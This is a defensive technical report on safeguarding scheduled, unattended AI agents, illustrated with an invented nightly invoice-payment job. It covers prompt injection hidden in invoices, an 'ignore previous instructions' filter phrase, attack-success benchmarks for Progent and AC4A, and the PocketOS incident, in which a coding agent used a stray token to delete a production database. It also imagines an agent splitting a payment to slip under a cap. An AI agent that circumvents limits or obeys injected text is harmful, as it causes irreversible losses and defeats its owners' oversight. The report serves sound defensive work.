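# Safeguards for AI agents that run unattended on a schedule

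## What an unattended scheduled run is

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can act on its output, for example by opening a file, querying a database, sending an email or changing a record. Many agents work in a chat window or a terminal, where someone types a request and reads the answer as it appears. In other cases, a program called a *scheduler* starts the agent at a set time or after a set event, such as the arrival of a new bug report, and the agent works while its owner is asleep or in a meeting. An *unattended run* is one execution of an agent during which no person is present to approve, correct or stop it.

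Schedulers are now standard in agent products. *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents* (Levi, 2026) lists them in products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Most of the jobs these companies suggest are routine chores. Anthropic suggests an agent that labels new issues in a bug tracker every weeknight and posts a summary for the morning. Microsoft suggests one that checks the health of a company's cloud applications each day and compares their error rates with the previous week's.

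From here on, this report uses an invented job as its example. At 02:00 each night, an agent reads ten new supplier invoices, matches each to its order, files ten payment requests through the accounting system's API (the interface other programs use to send it requests) and emails one summary to the finance team. The payment requests and the email are eleven writes in total, and everything else the agent does is reading.

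### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, a list of the available tools and the task. The model's reply either is a final message or contains a *tool call*, which is a request in a fixed format to read or change something outside the model. If there is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the history and sends the history back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

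The model has no direct access to the accounting system. It writes a request to pay invoice 4417, and the harness either sends that request to the system or doesn't. This is why many safeguards for unattended runs are built into the harness.

In the invoice job, the first answer might contain a call for the list of new invoices. The harness fetches the list, and the next answer contains a call for the first invoice. If every answer holds a single call, the run takes 32 tool calls (one listing, ten readings, ten order look-ups, ten payment requests and one email) and 33 answers, counting the closing message. But an answer can also hold several calls. Anthropic's harness can run read-only calls at the same time and runs calls that modify things one after another, according to the documentation for its agent-building kit. An agent that requests all ten invoices at once, then all ten orders,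 then all ten payments, finishes the same job just as correctly in six answers.

Of the 32 calls, 21 change nothing. The other 11 have *side effects*, which are lasting changes such as a payment, an email or a deleted file. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has edited, and the closing message is a kind of sign-off. The invoice agent's closing message might read "filed ten payments", but that message is also model output, so whether the payments were filed has to be checked in the accounting system.

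By default, the model decides when the loop ends. GitHub's *The agent loop* calls the harness of its Copilot agent "purely mechanical". The harness executes the model's requests and calls the model again, and the model determines when to stop. Anthropic notes that without limits its loop runs until the model finishes on its own. GitHub also distinguishes a signal that fires whenever the loop ends from one that appears only if the model declares the task complete, which depends on the model's own judgement of its work. When Copilot works autonomously and the loop ends without that declaration, the harness inserts a message in the user's place telling the model that it has not finished.

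As the history nears its maximum length in a long job, Anthropic's harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit specific early instructions. A rule like "never pay an invoice that has no order" could be lost this way if it appeared only in the opening prompt. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts again with every request. The model then continues to receive the rule, but this doesn't enforce it.

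### Why a scheduled agent is a different thing from a cron job

Cron, a decades-old Unix scheduler, runs commands at the times listed in a table. A line that begins `0 3 * * *` runs its command at 03:00 every day. The command can be a backup script or an agent, and cron handles both the same way. *Codex CLI Automations and Scheduled Tasks* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example with this schedule, in which cron runs a short script that starts Codex with an English instruction to look for vulnerable software dependencies and fix the critical ones.

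Engineers' expectations of cron, however, come from running scripts. Google's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* sorts jobs by how much harm a malfunction would do. A clean-up job can safely launch twice or, if it runs every five minutes, miss a turn. It isn't safe to send a mass newsletter twice or skip a monthly payroll job. If it has to choose, Google prefers a skipped launch to a double one. Google Cloud's hosted scheduler instead guarantees at least one launch per scheduled time. In rare cases it launches a job more than once, and the customer's code has to make the repeat harmless (engineers call such code *idempotent*). Either policy can cause problems for the invoice job, since a double launch can pay ten suppliers twice and a skipped one leaves them all unpaid.

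Both policies depend on the owner knowing what a second launch would do. The owner of a script can find out by reading it. If the script files the ten payments and labels each request with the invoice number, a second launch sends the same ten requests with the same labels, and an accounting system that checks labels can drop them. An agent, however, writes its requests anew on each launch. The second time, it might merge two invoices from one supplier into a single payment, or build the label from the supplier's name and the date, and the accounting system would treat these as new requests.

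Successful tests and past runs are evidence that an agent's next run will succeed, but weaker evidence than they would be for a fixed script. A script follows the same instructions on every run, and only its data and surroundings can differ. An agent's next step depends on everything in its history, including whatever suppliers wrote in the invoices it has read.

Finishing without an error is also weaker evidence of success for an agent than for a script. A carefully written script stops with an error when one of its steps fails. Anthropic warns that the status "Succeeded" for its scheduled agents describes how the session ended, not whether the agent did the work. In those runs, blocked network requests, missing tools and tasks the agent could not complete appear only in the transcript. A run can therefore be a *false success*, meaning that its record shows completion although the work is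 missing or wrong.

Vendors present this flexibility as the selling point, and it does help with some jobs. GitHub contrasts workflows made of predefined steps with plain-language instructions that an agent interprets in context. Microsoft says its version "isn't a cron job running a script" and gives the example of an agent noticing that error rates have risen 15% from one day to the next while they are still below the alert threshold. A script that expects the total in the bottom right corner of an invoice breaks when a supplier redesigns the page, but an agent will probably cope. However, Microsoft's example illustrates what the product is for and is not a measurement, and neither company's description says how much an agent's steps vary from night to night. An agent is therefore less predictable than a script, but it is unclear by how much.

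Fixed code outside the agent therefore has to provide a guarantee that used to come with the script. For example, if the accounting system refuses a second payment for the same invoice, it no longer matters much how the agent words the request. Independent checks on results are also more valuable with an agent, though Google's engineers, in the original ACM Queue version of their text, already advised owners of ordinary cron jobs to monitor them, for instance by watching the jobs' effects separately from the scheduler.

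### Where the jobs run

The same nightly task can run in different places, and where it runs determines what the agent can access and who can see that it ran.

Some scheduled runs happen in a vendor's cloud. Anthropic launched its cloud scheduled tasks in April 2026 under the name "routines" and still labels them a research preview. Each task consists of a saved prompt, one or more code repositories and a set of connectors, which are links to services such as Slack. A clock, a web request or a GitHub event starts the task. Each trigger normally opens a new session on Anthropic's servers, so the owner's laptop can stay closed. Anything the agent does through the connectors appears under the owner's name.

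Another is a build pipeline, the service software teams use to compile and test their code automatically. GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows in public preview on June 11, 2026; they run inside GitHub Actions, the company's pipeline service. Each workflow is written as one file, with a header of settings and a body of instructions in plain language. The header sets when the workflow runs, which permissions it has, and which kinds of write it allows. In GitHub's sample, the header contains `on: daily` and permits one kind of write, creating an issue, while the body contains instructions to report on the past day's activity in the repository. The agent has read-only access by default, and a separate job applies the writes it proposes after an automated scan.

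The oldest arrangement is a cron entry on someone's own laptop or server. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* describes the command `codex exec`, which runs Codex from a script with no screen for a person to respond on. Codex starts in a read-only sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can change, and whoever writes the job has to loosen these restrictions explicitly. Vaughan's 03:00 script loosens them so the agent can edit files in its project folder.

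Where the agent runs makes a large difference to oversight. As Levi observes, a cloud agent can't read the files on a laptop or use the keys stored there. The platform can also list its runs. A cron entry is stored on one machine, and the vendor sees only sessions that look like any others. If the entry's author has approved the agent's tools in advance, the agent works with most of the author's own access, including passwords for cloud services and login keys for other machines. Anthropic's desktop app can also schedule local tasks, but they start only while the app is open and the computer is awake, so an invoice run scheduled for 02:00 won't start on time if the laptop was closed at midnight and is still asleep.

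### What goes missing with the person

A person watching an agent work does several jobs, the most obvious of which is approving risky steps. Levi argues that in an unattended run, approval becomes configuration, because the run's author grants each permission once and every later run uses it. These permissions accumulate. When a run fails at 2am for lack of a permission, the author adds it and nobody later removes it. Levi's account comes from a security vendor and describes incentives without counting incidents, but the products' own documentation shows the same problem. Scheduled runs in OpenAI's *Automations* normally never ask for approval, and a tool call that goes beyond the sandbox fails. Anthropic's cloud tasks normally use a second model, a classifier, to allow or block actions that would otherwise need approval. After repeated blocks, the session shows a question and waits for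 an answer, which can take hours if the task runs overnight. The author can't give consent in advance through the saved prompt, because Anthropic doesn't count that prompt as approval for actions during the run.

A person watching an agent also notices when it keeps repeating a step, such as looking up the same order for the twentieth time, and stops it. An unattended run has no such check unless somebody has built in a limit.

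Unusual errors are harder to handle. Suppose the accounting system accepts the sixth payment request and then the connection times out. A clerk would first check the accounting system for that payment. The agent has to choose its next step from the error text in its history. The supplier may be paid twice if the agent resends the request, or not at all if it moves on. The harness can make a repeat payment more likely. When Copilot stops early, GitHub's harness inserts an instruction not to declare the task complete after an error and to try to resolve the error first. That is reasonable for a failing software test, where another attempt takes a few seconds, but it could encourage an agent handling payments to resend a request without checking whether the first one went through.

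The last loss is the easiest to overlook, because nobody notices when a run doesn't happen. A person who starts a job by hand knows whether it started. If the link between Anthropic's cloud tasks and GitHub expires, the task skips its runs and switches itself off after 72 hours. Silence can equally mean that all is well, since OpenAI's automations archive a run automatically when there is nothing to report, and OpenClaw's *Automations*, the scheduler of an agent that people host themselves, can deliver a run's output to a chat channel, to another program or nowhere. In Vaughan's script, a comment states that cron will report failures by mail. But standard cron mails whatever a command prints and ignores its error code, and the script sends everything the agent prints to a log file, so a failure of the agent would most likely produce no mail.

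Each of these losses has a substitute, usually a cruder one than the person it replaces.

| What a person did | In the invoice run | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Approved risky steps | Looked at a payment before it went out | Narrow permissions from the start; a queue where the riskiest actions wait for a person |
| Noticed a loop | Saw the same look-up again and again | Hard limits: bounds on time, steps or money that hold whatever the model outputs |
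| Interpreted an odd error | Checked whether payment six existed | Retry rules; an idempotency key, a label that lets the service carry out a request at most once |
| Stopped the run | Closed the window | A stop control that works from outside the run |
| Saw that nothing had happened | Wondered where the summary was | A missed-run alarm, which fires when an expected sign of completed work is late; an effect ledger, an independent record of every side effect |

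A scheduled job is easier to govern than a conversation in one respect. Levi notes that its prompt, permissions, triggers and destinations are all written down before it runs, so a colleague can review them, whereas the risks of a person and an agent working together emerge as they work. But no review can cover the content that arrives when the job runs. The finance team can read every setting of the invoice job in advance, but not the ten invoices, which are written by outsiders.

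## Which tools, data and networks the run may use

Nobody at the company can check the invoices before the agent reads them, but the finance team can limit in advance how much harm the agent could do if it misreads one or obeys an instruction hidden in one (an attack known as *prompt injection*). The usual principle is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The agent can't ask anybody for more access at 02:00, so the owner has to set its permissions before the run starts.

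A job should have only the permissions it needs, even if the person who wrote it has more. A clerk may have the right to edit supplier records, but the invoice job never needs to. Software outside the model must enforce these permissions. An instruction like "pay only approved suppliers" is just more text in the model's history, next to whatever the suppliers wrote, whereas a harness that compares each payee with a list gives the same answer whatever the invoices contain. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls because an agent acts on the outside world only through them. A program can compare a tool call's name and arguments with a rule, whereas the model's reasoning is free text.

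### Tools, arguments, credentials, files and addresses

The bluntest restriction is to leave a tool out of the list that the harness sends to the model. PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting for scheduled runs called RunPolicy, which removes forbidden tools from the agent before the run and restores them afterwards. By default it removes tools for creating more scheduled jobs and messaging tools that expect a person to respond, but not command-line or file access. An author who wants to forbid those too must repeat the defaults in the new list, because it replaces the default list instead of adding to it. One example in PraisonAI's documentation forbids the command line and file access but leaves out the scheduling tools, so the agent can create more scheduled jobs. An allow-list is safer because it names the only tools that the run may have, and so excludes any tool that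 someone adds to the agent later.

RunPolicy also searches the starting prompt for a few fixed phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and cancels the run if it finds one or if the search crashes. The search doesn't cover the invoices, because the agent fetches them after the run starts.

By default, Anthropic's cloud tasks can read and write through every connector the owner has linked to the account, so the owner has to remove any that a task shouldn't use. For example, if a clerk has linked a calendar, a chat service and a shared drive, her invoice agent can use all three unless she removes them from the task.

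A list of allowed tools can't prevent misuse of a tool the job needs. Shi and colleagues tested an earlier defence that picks the tools for a task beforehand and ignores their arguments. It either blocked a tool the task depended on or left an attacker free to use it. The invoice agent can't work without the payment tool, so some limits must apply to that tool's arguments, such as the payee and the amount.

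Rules about tool calls also fail if the agent can reach the same service by another route. This usually requires a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves a program's identity. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* retells founder Jer Crane's account on X. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task. It found an API token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the database and its backups in nine seconds. The deletion required no confirmation, and nothing limited what the token could do. PocketOS later restored a partial backup, with large gaps in the data.

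This was not a scheduled job, and the account comes from the company that suffered the loss and blames the infrastructure. The agent wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken, but this is weak evidence of why it acted because the confession is also model output. The lesson about credentials holds whatever the agent's reasons were, because it had access to a token that could delete everything. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

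GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how Agentic Workflows keeps credentials away from the agent. In an ordinary build pipeline, tokens sit in settings and files that every program on the machine can read, so an agent with a command line could find them and publish them in a comment. In Agentic Workflows, the agent runs in its own container, a sealed-off part of the machine, with no secrets in it. A gateway in another container holds the keys for outside services, and a proxy holds the key for the language model. The agent sends its requests through the gateway and proxy without having access to the keys.

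An agent that uses its owner's credential also gets the owner's exemptions. The agent in one of Anthropic's cloud tasks saves its code changes to separate branches unless the prompt directs it elsewhere. Anthropic recommends GitHub's branch rules for firm control over where the changes go. However, GitHub generally applies those rules based on the access that the owner connected, so the scheduled run can bypass any rule that the owner can.

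A coding agent needs compilers and scripts from all over the machine, so GitHub lets it read the file system but not write to it, and covers selected folders with empty ones. The invoice agent needs only one temporary folder, which the harness should empty every night because hostile text left there can carry over into the next run.

Network rules limit where the agent can send what it has read. In Anthropic's default environment, the agent can reach package registries, cloud providers' APIs and common development sites, and requests to any other address fail. This list of allowed addresses doesn't apply to connectors, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers, so removing a service's address from the list doesn't block its connector. Because the default list includes cloud providers' APIs, an agent that found a stray cloud key could probably use it.

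### The invoice job's permissions

For the invoice job, the finance team might settle on the following.

| Layer | The run may | The run may not |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | List and read new invoices, look up orders, request payments, send the summary | Use a command line or browser, edit supplier records, create scheduled jobs |
| Payment arguments | Request one payment per invoice and ten per night, to an approved supplier, up to the order's total and never above $5,000 | Pay anyone else, or pay an invoice that has no order |
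| Email arguments | Send one message to the finance team's address | Choose another recipient |
| Credentials | Use, through the harness, a token that can read invoices and orders and create payment requests | See that token, or reach the clerk's own login |
| Files | Write to one temporary folder | Read or write anywhere else |
| Network | Reach the accounting system, the mail service and the model's provider | Reach any other address |

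The payment row has the most conditions because permission to "file payment requests" would otherwise allow almost any loss. Suppose invoice 4417 is for $1,250.00 and the agent reads it as $125,000. The supplier is genuine, so the payment would pass a check of the payee, and only a limit on the amount would stop it. Now suppose another invoice is for an ordinary $900 but contains a note that the supplier's bank details have changed and gives a stranger's account number. That payment would be within the limit on the amount, so only a limit on the payee would stop it.

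That limit has to apply to the account that receives the money. If the agent copies the account number from the invoice into its request, a fraudster can send an invoice with a genuine supplier's name and his own account number. The accounting system should therefore take only the supplier's identifier from the agent and look up the account number itself.

The $5,000 cap is also less strict than it looks. It allows a $4,800 payment for a $480 order, which is why the table also ties the amount to the order. Ten payments at the cap add up to $50,000 in a night. An agent that can't send $7,200 at once could send $3,600 twice, unless the harness accepts only one request per invoice. To enforce that rule, the harness has to keep a record of earlier requests, because each $3,600 payment looks acceptable on its own.

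Even if the agent follows the full set of conditions, it can still pay an approved supplier for goods that were never delivered, as long as the bill matches an order. Catching this requires a record of deliveries.

### Writes that wait until the agent has finished

GitHub's separation of reading from writing, mentioned in the previous section, gives the owner a place to apply such conditions. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated October 1, requires that the agent's job have no write permission. To create an issue, the agent sends a request to a small server, which checks the format and adds the request to a file. After the agent exits, a separate job picks up the file, checks the number of requests, removes suspicious content from the text, and makes the change with a credential the agent never had. Under the draft, each of these jobs should also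 have only the permission it needs, so a job that creates issues can't merge code. GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent can't modify a repository directly under this arrangement.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* sets a limit on most kinds of write. By default, a run can open one issue, remove labels three times and close ten pull requests (proposed code changes). Depending on its configuration, a workflow can publish text or merge a pull request without human review. If a workflow's author lists no writes, GitHub still lets it create one issue. GitHub acknowledges in its draft that an agent may stay within every limit and still produce something plausible but inappropriate.

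An invoice job built this way would read the ten invoices, leave a file containing ten payment requests and one email, and exit. Fixed code would then test each payment against the conditions in the table. The agent would write "filed ten payments" in its summary before any payment had gone out, so the sentence would be a prediction. To handle this, GitHub returns an identifier for each request, which confirms only that the server has recorded it, and lets one request depend on the success of others. The job could make the email depend on all ten payments, so that it would fail if any of them failed. GitHub's mechanism wouldn't undo the payments that had already succeeded.

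It would be simpler for the fixed code to write the summary itself, from the accounting system's replies. A drawback of the separation, though, is that if the accounting system rejects a payment because the order number is missing a digit, the agent that could have corrected it is no longer running.

### When a step needs approval at 02:00

Suppose the seventh invoice is a legitimate bill for $7,200, which is above the limit. A manager would approve it in seconds, but she is asleep. The harness can refuse the payment and let the agent continue, or end the run, or pause it until she wakes up.

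By default, Progent refuses a blocked call and lets the agent carry on. The agent receives an error that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments and continuing with the task. In the invoice run, the last three suppliers are then paid on time, and the summary lists the seventh as unpaid. The suggestion is risky here because the agent could follow it by splitting the payment in two. The agent in the PocketOS account also worked around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes better behaviour, with Claude usually finding a safer way to proceed after a block, or asking. For payments, a better error message would tell the agent to leave the invoice for a person and go on to the next one.

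Ending the run makes sense if the refused action suggests a problem with the whole run. An agent that tries to change a supplier's bank details has probably read something hostile, and the owner won't want it to handle the remaining invoices. But a single large bill is no reason to stop. If the run ended at the seventh of ten invoices, six would be paid, one refused and three not attempted, and whoever restarted the job would have to work out which were which.

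Anthropic's cloud tasks can stall waiting for a person's answer, even though they use a classifier, a second model that decides on actions in place of a person. The classifier came out in March 2026, and Willison (2026) quotes the launch documentation in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Before each action, the classifier reads the conversation and blocks the action if it goes beyond the task, targets infrastructure that the classifier doesn't recognise as trusted, or seems to result from hostile content. According to Anthropic, fixed rules apply first, so a "deny" rule still blocks an action and an "ask" rule still produces a prompt, whatever the classifier would have decided. An ask rule is harmless when someone is at the desk, but it stops a scheduled run until somebody answers. Anyone who moves a job from the desk to a schedule should therefore turn most ask rules into deny rules.

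Repeated blocks also make the run wait. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide, puts the threshold at three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. It adds that repeated blocks abort the session if a script started Claude Code in non-interactive mode. The same invoice job could therefore wait for an answer when it runs in Anthropic's cloud but abort when cron starts it on a laptop.

Waiting leaves the decision to the manager, but it holds up the three invoices behind the large one and only works if an alert tells her that the run is stuck. The situation may also change by 09:00, for example if the buyer cancels the order. *Auto Mode*, another unofficial guide, describes a more deliberate way to wait, in which a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call can return "defer" to pause the session at that call. When a later command resumes the session, the program evaluates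 the call again, so it could check whether the order still exists.

If the agent is separated from the code that carries out its requests, as in GitHub's design, the run doesn't have to wait for approval. The agent finishes a few minutes after 02:00, the fixed code sends nine payments, and the tenth request stays in a queue until the manager arrives. GitHub's draft specification dismisses manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation. That criticism is fair when somebody must approve every write, but less so when only one payment in ten needs a decision. Refusing that payment, sending the others and keeping the refused request for a person would be hard to improve on for the invoice job.

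### Progent and AC4A

Progent, a system from Shi and colleagues, has a small language for permissions. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when the arguments meet set conditions. For the invoice job, a rule could allow the payment tool when the payee is on a given list and the amount is at most 5,000. Progent checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. A rule can also set whether a blocked call returns an error to the agent, notifies the user or ends the run.

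Shi and colleagues wanted Progent to handle arbitrary requests, so they have a language model draft a policy from the user's task and propose changes as the agent learns more. A hostile email might lead that model to permit something dangerous, so Progent sorts the proposed changes by logic alone. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether the new policy would allow any tool call that the old one did not. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval. In the experiments, 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. An unattended job can use a setting that rejects every change that needs approval.

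The main test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in banking, Slack, travel booking and email. The attacker places instructions in the data that the agent reads and succeeds if the agent carries them out. A second test set, ASB, has ten other scenarios. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues ran every test in the table below with the setting that accepts all proposed changes, except for the row in which the first policy stayed fixed.

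| Test | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, first policy kept fixed | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues chart task success and report that Progent maintains it, with at most a marginal reduction for some models when there is no attack. With GPT-4o, the agent completed more tasks when Progent could update the policy than when the initial policy stayed fixed.

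The drop from 39.9% to 1.0% is large, but it was measured on a model from August 2024. Most of the attacks already failed against Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, without the protection, so adding it prevents fewer successful attacks on a newer agent. The tests also leave out attacks like an inflated bill from an approved supplier. Shi and colleagues excluded two travel tasks in which hostile text steers the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because they don't claim that Progent stops attacks that stay within the task's permissions.

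*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Progent covers only tool calls, so an attack on the agent's written answer gets through. It adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may loosen the policy through the update mechanism. Rejecting every update that expands the policy prevents the last problem. Writing policies by hand is easier for a scheduled job than for a benchmark because the job's task is the same every night, so a person can write the rules once and a colleague can review them. Rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand for ASB reduced attack success to 0%.

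*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resources an agent uses instead of to its tools. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Applications arrange their resources as trees, so permission for a year covers all its months. When the agent makes a call, a function written by the application's developer works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the owner's grants cover all of them.

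With AC4A, one permission covers every route. If the invoice agent could file payments through both the API and the accounting system's website, AC4A would apply the same permission to both and hide the website buttons that the agent may not use. Progent would need a rule for each tool, and it can't yet handle clicks on a screen. But AC4A depends on accurate descriptions from developers. If a function lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. On web pages, anything that the configuration doesn't mention stays visible.

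AC4A is also poorly suited to the limits that payments need. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that it can't directly express a condition such as "checkout under 200 USD". The application would have to treat small purchases as a separate type of resource. Permissions last until somebody removes them, so permission to pay invoice 4417 would still be valid after the first payment.

The evidence for AC4A is a demonstration on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. Sharma and Grossman deliberately triggered forbidden requests, and AC4A blocked them. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June, and it could not book a flight or read the credit card until the user granted each permission. They did not measure attack success or task success, so there is no before-and-after figure to compare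 with Progent's. They also offer a mode in which a language model grants any missing permission and the agent retries. This would let an overnight run continue, but they describe it as "not secure at all" apart from the log it leaves.

### Tasks nobody foresaw

Narrow permissions limit an agent's flexibility, which is its advantage over a script, because a list of permissions contains only what somebody planned for. If a supplier sends a link to its billing portal instead of a PDF, an agent with a browser and an open network might well fetch the invoice, but the invoice run in the table above can't. Loosening the permissions during the run isn't a good solution because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a genuine need for more access and an attacker's request for it both arrive inside the result of a tool call.

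The finance team can discover many of these cases before the job handles any money. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a dry run in which the agent does all its work but GitHub replaces every write with a preview of its contents. The workflow's author can also preview only one risky kind of write and let the others go ahead. Two weeks of dry runs would give the finance team 140 proposed payments to compare with the ones a clerk made. The dry runs would not show how the accounting system would respond to the requests, and a portal link might not come up in those two weeks.

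After launch, refused requests provide the same kind of information. AC4A logs each denial and displays the permission that would have allowed the access. GitHub gives its agents a way to report a missing tool or data. When the agent is refused access to the portal link, one payment is late and the log records the refusal. In the morning, a person decides whether the job should have access to the portal. For payments, this is usually better than letting the agent improvise, but for an agent that handles urgent alerts, the delay might do more harm than the extra access.

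Adding permissions in response to logged denials also contributes to the accumulation that Levi described. The team can limit this by giving each new permission an end date. AC4A's log records the permissions a run used as well as those it lacked, so the team can also delete any that no run has used for three months.

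## How a run starts and what it inherits from earlier runs

The invoice job's trigger fires at 02:00. The scheduler checks whether the previous run has finished and opens a session, and the harness sends the model the saved prompt. Mistakes at this stage often produce no error message. The agent works normally, but at the wrong hour, on the wrong invoices or alongside another copy of itself.

### Setting the clock

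Owners can easily get the start hour wrong because schedulers use different time zones. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, presets such as "daily" use local time, but plain cron expressions use UTC, so `0 2 * * *` starts a run at 22:00 in New York in summer. In an open Claude Code session, the same expression means 02:00 local time. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, a job without a specified time zone uses the host machine's, so its start time can shift by hours when the owner moves it to a rented server.

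Because of daylight saving time, 02:00 in Berlin doesn't exist on one Sunday in March and occurs twice on one Sunday in October. According to the release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1*, its scheduler skips nonexistent local times and uses the first of two repeated ones, so the 02:00 invoice job would miss one night each spring. A scheduler without such a rule might run it twice on one night each autumn. Moving the job to 04:00 avoids both problems.

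Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, which documents the scheduler of an agent called Hermes, describes a less visible fault. Hermes corrects schedules when the owner's time zone changes. If it applied this correction to a job with its own fixed time zone, it could mistake a due run for a future one and move it to the next slot, and the job "silently never fires". Hermes therefore excludes such jobs from the correction.

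Schedulers also limit how often a job can recur. Anthropic's cloud tasks can run at most once an hour. Docker's *Scheduler Tool* sets a minimum interval of one minute, because each launch usually calls the model and someone might type `every:1s` instead of `every:1h`. That minimum still allows `every:1m`, which launches a job 1,440 times a day instead of the 24 times for `every:1h`.

### When the last run is still going

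An invoice run scheduled for 02:00 each night might make six payments and then stall on a permission request that nobody answers. If it is still stalled when the next run is due, the scheduler can start the new run alongside it, skip the new run, queue it, or replace the old run with it.

Starting a new run while the old one waits for an answer is the most dangerous choice for payments. The new run could find four unpaid invoices from the night before and pay them. When somebody answers the old run's question in the morning, the old run would pay the same four again, unless the harness's record of payments covers both runs. Anthropic's GitHub triggers start separate sessions, so two updates to one pull request produce two runs, but for a code review the worst result is probably some duplicate comments.

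Skipping a launch while the previous run is still going prevents the double payment. Solace's *Scheduling Tasks (Experimental)* describes this policy for the scheduler in the company's Agent Mesh platform. The scheduler runs one execution of each task at a time and records a launch that comes due during a run as "Skipped" in the history. But a run that never ends would block every later night's run, so this policy needs a time limit on each run.

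A queued run starts when the previous run finishes. This is safe for the invoice job if the agent lists the unpaid invoices after it starts, but not if it uses a list that came with the trigger hours earlier. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a mix of queueing and skipping for the agent's periodic check-ins. If the agent is busy, OpenClaw skips a routine check-in until its next scheduled time, since the next one will look at the same things. It retries a check-in that carries an event, because the event might not come again.

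Replacing the old run suits a job such as refreshing a dashboard, where only the newest result matters. In the invoice job, replacement could cut off the old run after it sent a payment request but before it received the answer. Skipping the new run is the better default here, provided the next run to start picks up whatever is still unpaid.

### When a start was missed

If the scheduler's machine is down at 02:00, the scheduler needs a rule for whether to run the job late. By default, Solace runs a missed task if it is less than ten minutes late and otherwise skips it and records how late it was. Hermes allows a delay of half the interval between runs, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. Past that limit, it makes a single catch-up run unless the owner has chosen to skip late runs. If a restart keeps the server down from 01:50 to 02:15, Hermes still pays the suppliers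 that night, but under Solace's default they wait another day. Ten minutes is a reasonable limit for a task that runs every half hour but too short for a nightly one.

Neither scheduler replays every missed start. After an outage of several nights, each launches the job at most once to catch up.

Whether catching up is safe depends on how the job chooses its invoices. Suppose the prompt tells the agent to pay everything received in the last 24 hours. If Tuesday's run starts at 07:30 instead of 02:00, it pays only the invoices received since 07:30 on Monday, and no run ever pays those that arrived between 02:00 and 07:30 on Monday. Wednesday's run starts on time and looks back to 02:00 on Tuesday, so it pays the invoices that arrived between 02:00 and 07:30 on Tuesday a second time. If the scheduler had dropped Tuesday's run, a whole day's invoices would have stayed unpaid.

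The job should therefore select invoices by their status in the accounting system, such as "approved and unpaid", and never by date. A late run will then still find the right invoices. The limit of ten payments a night creates a smaller problem, because ten new invoices arrive every day. After one skipped night, the job would stay ten invoices behind until somebody raised the limit.

When a run crashes halfway through, the choice is again between the risk of paying twice and the risk of not paying. Hermes moves a job's next start time forward before it launches the run, so a run that crashes after six payments doesn't start again each time the machine restarts. Like Google's cron service, it risks missing a run to avoid repeating one. These faults occur in software that people use. OpenClaw's notes for version 2026.8.1 list fixes for duplicate runs, stalled schedules and completed work that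 ran again.

### When a credential stays broken

A job with an expired password will fail every night until somebody replaces the password. Anthropic sets a 72-hour limit for a lost GitHub connection, and the task resumes automatically if the owner reconnects within that time. Solace and OpenClaw instead switch off a recurring job after ten consecutive failures by default. According to its earlier 2026 documentation, OpenClaw kept recurring jobs enabled and only lengthened the delay between attempts.

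An hourly job takes ten hours to fail ten times, but the invoice job takes ten nights. Solace lets the operator change the number, and two or three would make more sense for a nightly job that pays people.

A count of failures also misses false successes. If the accounting system rejects the agent's token and the agent ends its session normally, the scheduler could record a success and reset the count. A few lines of fixed code can prevent this by making a harmless read request with the same token before the model starts. If the accounting system rejects the request, the code records a failure and ends the run without calling the model.

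### What *Agents of Chaos* observed

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what these schedulers were like to use early in the year. The team ran OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines with email, Discord and command-line access, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Six agents used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. OpenClaw could start work without a person in two ways. By default, a *heartbeat* prompted the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist in its main conversation. A cron job started at a set time and could run in its own session.

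Both were buggy, and scheduled tasks "frequently failed to fire". Some agents had no working cron jobs for the first few days. People noticed the failures and restarted jobs or sent messages such as "check email", so most of the apparently autonomous work had some human help.

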